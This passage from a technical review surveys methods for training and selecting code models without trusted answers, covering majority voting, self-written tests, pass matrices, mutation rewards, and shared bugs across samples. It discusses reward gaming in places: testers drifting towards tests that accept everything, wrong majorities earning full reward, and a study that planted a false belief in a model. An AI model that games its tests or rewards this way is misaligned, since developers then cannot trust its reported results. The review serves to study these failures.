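|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Preference training with real tests | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Pseudo-tests, first round | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| Pseudo-tests, first round, with fewer tests | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Pseudo-tests, third round | 19.1% | 24.3% |

In the first round, pseudo-tests did slightly better than real ones, although only 62.7% of them had the right expected output. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of tests. Each problem had about ten pseudo-tests but only about five real ones, so the real tests missed faulty programs more often. When they capped the pseudo-tests at the number of real tests, both scores fell below the starting point. Having enough tests therefore seems to matter a great deal when many are wrong, though the half-point advantage over real tests is too small to be strong evidence.

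The share of correct pseudo-tests rose to 66.8% in the second round and stayed there in the third. Jiao and colleagues warn that training repeatedly on the same problems leads to overfitting, because the model stops finding new correct programs to learn from. The further gains may therefore come partly from the new problems as well as from better labels.

Zhang and colleagues got weaker results when they ran PFPO on their own three models. PFPO lowered average pass@1 by 1.5% on CodeLlama and 3.0% on DeepSeek-Coder, and raised it by 0.9% on Qwen2.5-Coder. This may be partly because their models had not gone through the initial fine-tuning on checked solutions, but the training problems and benchmarks were also different.

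### UCoder: writing the problems too

ConSelf and PFPO both start from existing problems. In *UCoder*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own programming problems, rate their quality, and then write about 100 test inputs, followed by 128 programs, for each problem. They used versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning).

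The selection rule first removes programs that fail to run on more than 20% of the inputs, then takes the largest group with identical outputs. Within that group, it prefers programs that run on the most inputs and have the lowest perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability per token that is low when confidence is high. The model then trains on the chosen programs, and the process repeats for up to six rounds. The preprint, *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), grouped programs by which tests they passed, which would have required expected outputs. The published version groups them by their outputs.

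Wu and colleagues support the rule with a theorem. Assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least k of the n samples are correct, and that any two wrong programs return the same output on a test with probability at most p, which is below 1. With enough test inputs T, the largest group contains only correct programs with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - n^2 p^{|T|}$$

The last term bounds the chance that some pair of wrong programs agrees on every input. With 128 programs and 100 inputs, this bound is practically zero when p is 0.5 and about 0.44 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.95, it is far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The formula also multiplies p by itself once per input, which treats agreement on one input as independent of agreement on the others. But two median programs with the same bug agree on every input, no matter how many are tested. The theorem therefore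 doesn't account for shared bugs, which are the mistakes that matter most for this kind of training.

The benchmark results were good, particularly for the smallest model. The table compares pass@1 at round 0, when each model had trained only on the starting data, with pass@1 at the round Wu and colleagues selected as best.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, round 0 to 6 | 77.4% → 83.5% | 72.0% → 85.2% | 13.0% → 22.9% |
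| 14B, round 0 to 5 | 83.5% → 87.8% | 75.9% → 86.5% | 22.1% → 20.6% |
| 32B, round 0 to 4 | 86.0% → 89.0% | 86.2% → 89.7% | 22.1% → 21.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, but not on HumanEval. At 32 billion parameters, the official version scored much higher on LiveCodeBench (31.4% to 21.4%). Two larger models improved on short exercises but got worse on contest problems, so they may be learning to answer in the right form more than to solve harder problems.

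The round-by-round results also warrant some caution. For the 7-billion-parameter model, rounds 2 and 4 have identical scores on all ten measures, which is very unlikely for two separate training runs and suggests an error in the table. Choosing the best round also requires benchmark tests with trusted answers.

Wu and colleagues also compared selection rules, and the results don't favour agreement on its own. Averaging their ten scores for each model gives the following:

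| Selection rule | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UCoder rule | 44.2% | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| Lowest perplexity | 44.0% | 50.2% | 52.6% |
| Largest group only | 41.9% | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| Random successful program | 41.6% | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Picking from the largest group worked about as well as picking at random among programs that succeeded. Picking the program with the lowest perplexity came close to the full rule on the two smaller models. One explanation is that these self-written problems are mostly easy enough that a program that runs is usually right, so voting corrects little. Another is that programs with low perplexity are cleaner examples to imitate. Either way, UCoder's improvement isn't strong evidence for voting.

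### Voting compared with training on the vote

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, tested the vote both as a way to choose programs and as a training signal, using the same model and benchmark. They discard programs that fail on any input. Each remaining program c_i then gets a point for every other program that returns the same output on an input:

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\,[\,o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}\,]$$

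Here o_{i,k} is the output of program i on input k, and K is the number of inputs. Unlike MBR-exec, this formula gives partial credit, so two good programs that differ on one unusual input still raise each other's scores. In the median example, a wrong program scores 22, a correct one 20 and the unsorted one 12.

On recent LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 30.8% with a single sample on average. Choosing a program by vote from 64 samples raised this to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so voting closed more than half of the gap between a typical sample and a perfect choice. Voting also did better than choosing programs by how similar their text was. Launer and colleagues ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, which are probably better than those a model would write.

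On hard problems, a model can do better than voting by training on related problems that it writes for itself. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) compared this training with the same vote on LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once, but in fewer than 70% of 512 attempts. The training beat the vote even though it did not use the target problem's test inputs.

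For the training experiment, Launer and colleagues used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the problems it will be tested on, without their answers. A program received a reward of 1 if it matched the voted outputs on every input and 0 otherwise. The voted outputs came either from the single winning program or from a separate vote on each input, which can produce a combination of outputs that no single program returned.

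| Training | One sample | Vote over 64 | At least one correct in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| Winning program's outputs, 32 samples | 34.4% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Separate votes, 32 samples | 36.6% | 40.5% | 46.6% |
| Winning program's outputs, 128 samples | 36.9% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Separate votes, 128 samples | 36.8% | 38.9% | 46.6% |

Single-sample accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points, but none of the trained models reached the 41.2% the original model achieved by voting. The share of problems with at least one correct program fell in all four runs. The standard errors are around 4 points, so none of these drops is convincing alone, though they all go in the same direction. In a separate run, Launer and colleagues trained on half the problems, and accuracy on the other half rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, which is also within the margin of error.

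Launer and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt what it could already get by voting. This is useful because running one program takes much less compute than running 64, but it doesn't let the model solve more problems. Similar training has produced larger gains in mathematics. They think code is different because wrong programs often agreed with each other and so received the full reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, found the same weakness in two Qwen3 models. Of the programs that matched the majority on every input, 44% were wrong for one model and 52% for the other.

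## Rewarding programs with tests the model wrote itself

A model that writes its own tests has to guess the expected output for each input from the problem statement, without running any of the sampled programs. This guess may be easier to get right than the program itself. For example, it is easier to work out that the median of [1,2,3,4] is 2.5 than to write a function that finds the median of every list. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, consider this ease the most important advantage of self-written tests.

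### The pass matrix

The developer runs every sampled program on every sampled test and records the results in a pass matrix, with a row for each program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the program passes the test. Suppose the model in the median example also writes five tests. Three use odd-length lists and have the correct expected output. The other two use even-length lists and give the upper middle value as the expected output, the same mistake that six of the model's ten programs make.

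| Programs | [1,2,3] → 2 | [3,1,2] → 2 | [5] → 5 | [1,2,3,4] → 3 | [5,6,7,8] → 7 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 that return the upper middle value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 that are correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 that does not sort | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A developer who rewards programs for passing all five tests would reward only the six wrong programs. If the last two tests had expected 2.5 and 6.5, only the three correct programs would have passed all five, even though they are a minority.

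### CodeT: counting programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used the pass matrix to choose which program to submit. The same model writes the programs and the tests. The prompt for tests contains the problem, an empty function and the start of an assert statement, so the model doesn't see any of its programs while writing them. CodeT collects up to 500 tests per problem, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group the score

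$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|$$

where |S_x| is the number of programs in the group and |S_y| the number of tests they pass. It then submits a program from the group with the highest score.

In the median example, the wrong programs score 6 × 5 = 30, the correct ones 3 × 3 = 9, and the unsorted one 2. CodeT would choose a wrong program even if all five tests were right, because the wrong programs would score 18 and the correct ones 15. The correct programs would need two more correct tests on even-length lists to lead, by 21 to 18.

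Counting programs can also correct for bad tests. One HumanEval problem asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. The model wrote 61 programs that handled the boundary correctly and passed 218 tests, and 30 that got it wrong but passed 226. Ranking by tests passed would have put the incorrect group first, but multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed put the correct group first.

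On HumanEval, CodeT raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, from 47.0% for a single sample to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode did, reached 55.1% with the same test inputs, so the model's guesses at the expected outputs added more than agreement between programs did. On CodeContests, a set of harder contest problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

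Better tests helped weaker models substantially. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, reached 36.7% on HumanEval with its own tests and 47.7% with tests written by code-davinci-002.

CodeT relies on the assumption that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. With a weaker version of Codex, it failed to rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues traced about 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous wording, missed corner cases and missing imports, and attributed the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem. They call a test toxic if the reference solution fails it but a sampled program passes it. Both of the bad median tests fit this definition.

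CodeT is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts it to throw out bad tests instead of bad programs.

### ZeroCoder: training the coder and the tester

CodeT leaves the model unchanged. ZeroCoder turns the pass matrix into rewards and uses them to train one model in two roles, as a coder that writes programs and as a tester that writes tests. At each step the model writes eight programs and eight tests per problem, and training alternates between updating the coder and the tester.

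Before training, Fan and colleagues filter the problems by the rank of their pass matrices. The rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It is 0 if no program passes any test and 1 if every program passes every test. ZeroCoder keeps problems with a rank of at least 2, where the programs differ in which tests they pass. This left between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 APPS training problems, depending on the model. About half of all problems had a rank of 0, so none of the starting programs for them passed any of the starting tests.

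Like ConSelf's entropy filter, the rank measures variety, not correctness. The median matrix has a rank of 3, so ZeroCoder would keep the problem even though its majority is wrong.

A selector then marks some of the programs as probably correct. Fan and colleagues tried three selectors:

- MaxPass takes the programs that pass the most tests.
- CodeT takes the group with the highest product.
- B4 compares different ways of dividing the programs and tests into correct and incorrect ones, and picks the most plausible. It has two settings, one for how rarely wrong programs pass wrong tests and one for how strongly to favour large groups.

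In the median example, the upper-middle programs are a large group that passes every test, so all three would choose them if B4 used its usual assumption that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests.

The coder's reward is 1 for each selected program and 0 for the others. The tester's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{agree}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mut}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The first term is 1 if a program picked at random from the selected ones passes the test. The last is −1 if the test doesn't run and 0 otherwise. On their own, these terms would give the maximum reward to a test that accepts every program, such as `assert True`. The middle term prevents this with mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program and counts how many of the altered versions, or mutants, a test rejects. A test that accepts everything rejects no mutants, so it scores zero on this term. The weight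 λ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so the tester first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones.

As printed, the formula would also reward a test that every program fails, because such a test rejects all the mutants. Fan and colleagues' code presumably leaves out tests that the original program fails, because the mutation scores in the paper are too low for them to have used the printed formula in their evaluation.

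Mutation testing doesn't check whether the selected program is right. Suppose the selector picks a median program that returns the upper of the two middle values. The test that expects 3 for [1,2,3,4] then gets the agreement reward and probably a good mutation score, while a correct test that expects 2.5 gets no agreement reward. Training then pushes both the program-writing and test-writing roles towards the same mistake.

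### Results with and without a trained tester

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged over MBPP, LiveCodeBench, Codeforces problems and the three difficulty levels of APPS.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Coder only, fixed self-written tests | 31.1% |
| Coder only, fresh self-written tests | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 35.1% |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3% |
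| ZeroCoder with B4, weaker setting | 36.3% |
| ZeroCoder with B4, better setting | 39.8% |
| ZeroCoder with B4, recalibrated on ten labelled problems | 42.2% |
| The same, without the mutation reward | 35.3% |
| Trusted solutions and tests | 43.2% |

Without any labels, ZeroCoder improved coding by up to 14.5% relative to the starting model, or about 5 percentage points. Training only the coder made it worse, by 10.4% with tests written once before training and by 5.2% with new tests at each step. Fan and colleagues suggest that the untrained tester fell behind the coder, so its tests could no longer separate correct programs from plausible wrong ones.

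That is a reasonable explanation, but the two setups differ in more than the tester. In the coder-only runs, a program had to pass every test to earn a reward, so a single wrong test could deny the reward to every correct program. ZeroCoder's selectors are less strict. Also, about three-fifths of the overall drop for the model trained on fixed tests came from a small part of the evaluation, the 60 hardest APPS problems, where it solved 3 instead of 11. The other two models lost less than 1.5 points in the coder-only runs.

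The 14.5% figure is the best of four label-free runs. B4 gained 5.1 points with one choice of settings and 1.6 with another, both taken from earlier work. A developer without trusted answers would not know which settings to use.

The tests became more demanding. On LiveCodeBench, the average self-written test rejected 6.2% of mutants before training and 20.1% after training with the better B4 setting. But the share of tests with correct expected outputs fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. With CodeT as the selector, that share rose to 91.3%, and the tests rejected 15.2% of mutants.

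The mutation reward seems to be essential for the largest model. Removing it from the recalibrated version lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above the starting point. The two smaller models lost about 2 points each. Mutation testing is slow, however. It took more than a third of each training step's time, and running the programs on the tests took almost half.

### Selector drift and ten labelled problems

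A selector applies the same rule throughout training, but the programs and tests change. MaxPass, for example, relies on most of the tests being right, and the share that are right can fall as the tester learns to write harder ones. Fan and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy selector drift. They measured it on 300 training problems by checking what share of the selected programs failed the official tests at different points in training. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose, so the rewards became less accurate while the model was supposed to be improving.

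Their remedy is to recalibrate B4 before every training step. The model writes programs and tests for ten problems that have trusted solutions and tests. The developer then tries 80 combinations of B4's two settings and keeps the one whose selected programs most often pass the trusted tests. This took 2% of the training time and raised the gain over the starting model to 21.6%, close to the result of training with trusted answers throughout.

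The ten problems also served as ordinary training examples with trusted rewards. With fixed selectors and the same ten examples but no recalibration, the model reached only 35.0% to 37.4%. A few labels therefore seem to help much more when used to adjust the selection rule than when used to train the model directly.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The better B4 setting scored 39.8% without labels and 37.1% with them. Ten correct examples should hardly do harm, so differences of two or three points are probably due to chance. Ten problems allow only eleven possible scores, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. However, calibration sets of 50 or 100 problems did not do much better, and recalibration outperformed the fixed selectors on all three models.

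### CURE: learning to test from trusted tests

CURE, the method from Wang and colleagues, also trains one model as coder and tester, but it isn't label-free. It needs no reference solutions, but every training problem comes with trusted tests. The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests that its program passes, so the self-written tests do not affect it. The trusted tests also sort the sampled programs into correct and wrong ones, and this determines the tester's reward:

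- A test that every correct program passes earns one point for each wrong program it rejects.
- A test that some correct program fails loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

With trusted labels in the median example, the test that expects 3 for [1,2,3,4] would get −6, because the correct programs fail it and six wrong ones pass. A test that expects 2.5 would get +6. ZeroCoder's agreement reward would favour the test that expects 3 if its selector had chosen the upper-middle programs.

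Wang and colleagues derive this reward from a condition for when more self-written tests help. Let p_u be the probability that a test is correct, p_01 the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p_00 the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that tests are independent and that correct programs fail wrong tests. As the number of tests grows, a correct program becomes certain to pass more of them than a wrong one only if

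$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

In the median example, p_u is 0.6, and the upper-middle programs pass all the tests, right or wrong. This gives μ = 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.4. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong programs' lead more certain. The outcome therefore depends on which mistakes the tests contain, as well as how many. Random errors in the expected outputs do little harm if no wrong program matches them.

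CURE trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and single-sample coding accuracy by 5.3 points. The accuracy of programs chosen from 16 candidates using 16 self-written tests rose by 9.0 points. The models improved most at writing tests, which they had done poorly at first. Before training, only 26.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's tests were correct on LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions.

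In another experiment, a CURE-trained model with 4 billion parameters wrote the tests for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no trusted tests in that run. The gains were similar to those from trusted tests. But the tester had already been trained with trusted tests, and it was much better at programming than the larger model, solving 74.6% of LiveBench's coding problems compared with 36.4%. The experiment therefore shows that a good outside tester can replace human-written tests, which is different from a model learning from tests it wrote itself.

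A simpler scheme, which rewards a test whenever all correct programs pass it, did worse. Under it, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift towards tests that accept everything permissiveness collapse. They also point out that tests from one model tend to cluster on the same common inputs, so 16 tests may contain little more information than a few.

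CoVer removes a test if it has the same input as another test or if exactly the same programs pass both. It then rewards each remaining test according to how informative its results are about the share of trusted tests each program passes. At 7 billion parameters, CoVer averaged 35.9% on five coding benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for CURE. Both methods need trusted tests during training.

### Absolute Zero: tasks with answers from Python

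A model can also write the tasks, and then choose ones that a computer can answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model propose and solve tasks about short Python programs, starting from a single example that returns its input unchanged. There are three types of task:

- Deduction: given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
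- Induction: given some inputs, their outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden inputs.

Python runs the proposed program to get the answer. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or return different outputs on two runs. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task solved in one of eight attempts gives the proposer 0.875, so it learns to write tasks that are hard but possible.

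Training raised average accuracy on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench by 3.1 to 5.0 points for five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, slightly above the 61.3% of the best comparable model trained on human-selected coding problems. Most of the increase came from LiveCodeBench, where its accuracy rose from 19.9% to 31.7%, while on MBPP+ it gained only 0.3 points. These models had no instruction tuning, so part of the improvement may again come from learning to give answers in a usable form.

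Deduction tasks ask what a program returns, so running it in Python gives the correct answer. Induction tasks also depend on what the program is meant to do, which Python can't check. The model writes that description itself, and nothing compares it with the program. Suppose the model writes a program that returns the upper of the two middle values in an even-length list, but describes it as "returns the median". For [1,2,3,4], the program returns 3 although the median is 2.5, and training would reward a solver for treating 3 as the median.

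In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote one-sentence tasks, such as counting the numbers in a list that are at most 5, and programs to answer them. A solver saw only the sentence and the input, and trained on those of its answers that matched the program's output.

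At the start of one run, the program's output followed the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the solver gave the right answer in at most 3% of samples in each of four runs. When a copy of the model without the planted mistake wrote the answering programs, the share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58%. That copy in effect supplied the right reading, so these figures are an upper bound on what a second, more independent program could do.

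Running code did correct the model's mistakes about Python itself. The original model often answered that rounding 54.5 gives 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number and returns 54. It made this mistake in 61% of samples and a similar one about division with negative numbers in 41%. After training on executed answers, both rates fell to between 4% and 19%.

A correct answer doesn't help if the solver never produces it. Chauhan and colleagues trained only on tasks that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight, much as Absolute Zero gives its proposer no reward for impossible tasks. They had taught the model to count from zero when a task asked for "the k-th smallest" number, which it did in 99% to 100% of samples. In one strongly trained run, the outside program gave the right answer on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the solver almost never gave the same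 answer, so few of these tasks entered training.

The corrections could also introduce new mistakes. After learning the right meaning of "at most", the model began to count the next number above the limit when the limit itself was missing from the list. It did this in 18% to 38% of samples on such lists.

Tests cover only some inputs, a weakness that formal verification can remove. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) had a model propose formal specifications and trained a solver on programs that a verifier had proved to meet them. Accuracy was up to 9.6 times that of the baselines. But a proof shows only that a program meets the specification as written. If the specification wrongly requires the upper middle value, the verifier will accept a program that returns it.

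### Debugging against self-written tests

When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong, and a model that trusts a wrong test may break a correct program. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often this happens. Four models, all from 2024, wrote a program and ten tests for each problem. If the program failed a test, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and rewrote the program, up to twice. The study involved no training. The table shows accuracy on HumanEval, and the last column uses the benchmark's enlarged test suite.

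| Model | First attempt | After repair, own tests | After repair, trusted tests | Test suites with no errors | Correct programs that failed their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 91.5% | 95.1% | 59% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 87.2% | 97.6% | 57% | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.9% | 73.8% | 84.8% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 44% | 56% |

All four models improved their programs using test results when the tests were correct, but got worse when they used their own tests. Between 85% and 90% of the individual expected outputs were correct, but with ten tests per problem, many suites still had at least one mistake. On LiveCodeBench, however, repair improved GPT-4o from 46.0% to 48.0% and made the other three worse.

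Telling the model only that its program had failed usually did less harm than showing it the expected output. Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out both the verdict and the expected output, and instead showing the model how the program's variables changed as it ran. After two rounds, all four models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on LiveCodeBench than on their first attempt. The results on easier problems were mixed but mostly better than with self-written expected outputs.

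The same data look more favourable if the tests only filter programs and don't guide repairs. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 56% of first attempts were correct, depending on the model, compared with 82% to 95% of those that passed all of the model's own tests. However, the filter would discard at least 70% of the correct programs.

Part of this apparent accuracy comes from easy problems, where a model tends to get both the program and the tests right. Like a confidence score, the filter may be much worse at choosing between programs for the same problem. This could explain why self-written tests can look accurate overall yet reduce accuracy in ZeroCoder's coder-only runs.

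*TDD-Agent* (2026) addresses wrong expected outputs by letting the model revise both its tests and its code after a failure. If the program passes, the model gets a prompt suggesting that it add more tests. In the median example, a program that returns the upper of the two middle values passes all five tests, so the mistake would be found only if the same model then wrote a test with the right answer for an even-length list.

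## When most samples share the same bug

If two programs return different outputs for an input with only one correct output, at least one of them is wrong. If they return the same output, both may still be wrong. Agreement is therefore only evidence of correctness, and that evidence is weaker when a model's samples often make the same mistake.

### Incoherence: a lower bound on error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned disagreement into a measure. Incoherence, I, is the probability that two programs sampled for the same problem return different outputs on a random test input. Error, E, is the probability that one sampled program returns the wrong output. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most E + E, so

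$$I \le 2E$$

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. Suppose 60% of a model's samples share a bug that shows on a certain input, and the other 40% are correct. Two random samples then disagree on that input 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the error must be at least 24%. The true error is 60%. Incoherence would still be 48% if the 60% were correct and the 40% had the bug, and it would be zero if every sample had the bug.

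Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, using ten programs and 1,000 inputs per problem. When some outputs for a problem were wrong, the programs disagreed on at least one input 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. When the programs never disagreed, a sampled program still returned the wrong output 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with averages of 30% and 11% over all problems.

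Adding programs raised the detection rate more than adding inputs did. With GPT-4o, increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised the rate from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 added only about six points on each. Sampling more randomly also helped. The detection rate on MBPP was 54% at the least random setting and 81% at the most random.

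The paper reports no false positives, but that guarantee applies only to problems with a single correct output. Both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so the results may not carry over to harder problems.

### How often the majority is wrong

Xu and colleagues compared agreement among programs with results on hidden tests, using LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. Two Qwen3 models wrote ten test inputs for each problem, without expected outputs, and the researchers added the example inputs from the problem statement. They ran groups of 16 programs on these inputs and scored each program as PFPO does, by the share of inputs on which it returned the most common output in its group. If several outputs tied for most common, all counted. The table shows the share of programs that failed the hidden tests.

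| Agreement score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 or less | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.9 or more | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| 1.0 | 44.2% | 51.9% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that low agreement reliably indicates a wrong program, but high agreement does not reliably indicate a correct one. This is true for these models on this benchmark, but much of the asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the problems, since about 74% of all programs were wrong. For Qwen3-4B, an agreement score of 1.0 multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 3.6, and a score of 0.5 or less divided them by about 4. High and low scores were therefore almost equally informative.

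On easier problems, agreement looks much safer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared programs for HumanEval+ from four different models, each of which solved 81% to 93% of the problems alone. The programs behaved identically on 147 of the 164 problems, and 95.2% of those answers passed the tests. On the other 17, the most common behaviour passed only 52.9% of the time. Agreement was still no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than in Xu and colleagues' study. The chance of a correct ranking was about 75%, compared with 79% and 75% for the two Qwen3 models. Agreement is therefore least reliable on hard problems, which a model most needs to learn from.

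A program can also score 1.0 when the samples disagree. On one counting problem, seven of the 16 programs correctly returned 2, and the others returned 3, 0 or 1. The seven matched the most common output on every input, so they got the full score despite being a minority. If all 16 programs had returned different outputs, the tie rule would have given them all full credit.

A stricter rule accepts an answer only when the largest group contains a large share of the samples. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) reports that such a rule cut the error rate of accepted LiveCodeBench answers from about 65% to under 2%. However, a higher threshold leaves more problems unanswered. In training, the rule would probably keep mostly problems the model can already solve. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*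 (2025) argues that earlier methods could not both decline problems the model can't solve and reliably find correct programs it rarely writes.

### Why samples make the same mistake

One reason many samples can produce the same wrong output is a shared misreading of the problem. Researchers manually checked the wrong answers that had passed the strict agreement rule and traced them to misread prompts. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared three ways of specifying the same tasks. Stating all the constraints reduced both the number of failures and the number of different kinds, but adding only light structure was not enough. The choice of specification accounted for 44% of the variation in hidden-test failures. If a problem leaves a rule unstated, the samples may all make the same assumption about it.

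The test inputs can also miss the case that reveals a bug. Xu and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the sum 1 + N + N² + … + N^M, or "inf" if the sum is above a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten inputs, including N = 2 with M = 20 and with M = 30, but two were wrong. For N = 2 and M = 29, they printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". At M = 28 the sum is still below a billion, so with N = 2, only M = 29 would have revealed the mistake. Going from one input to ten raised the chance of ranking a correct program above a wrong one from 71% to 79%, but going to 20 added less than one percentage point.

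A third cause is shared training data. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found similar vulnerabilities in code from different models and identifies their training data as the most plausible origin. If a faulty pattern is common in public code, many samples may reproduce it even when the model interprets the problem correctly.

Shared mistakes also weaken checks that use a second model, or the same model in a second role. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a formula from earlier work on software reliability. Let b(x) be the chance that a model writes a flaw on problem x, and t(x) the chance that the check misses it. The average chance that a flaw gets through is

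$$P = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

Suppose the programmer's chance of introducing a flaw and the check's chance of missing it are both 0.1 on half of the problems and 0.9 on the other half. Each chance averages 0.5, so if the failures were independent, a flaw would get through 25% of the time. The actual figure is 41%, because the check tends to fail on the same problems as the programmer. Differences in difficulty alone can cause this overlap, even when people do both jobs. Ghanem argues that shared training data makes the overlap worse when one family of models writes, defends and attacks the same software, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

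### Measurements of shared errors

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models. The models wrote 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of them passed a screen of 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

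Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the circle through all three has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Ron and colleagues traced another group of failures to the specification, which didn't make clear how programs should compare an angle with a threshold.

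Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But 419 is also the number of inputs on which the Rust programs failed together, and those programs failed only on the two circle conditions. Voting thus removed the unusual bugs, but the common one remained wherever at least two of the three programs had it.

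Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured shared failures more broadly, with twelve models on 224 contest problems. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, chance predicts

$$E = \frac{F_1 F_2}{T}$$

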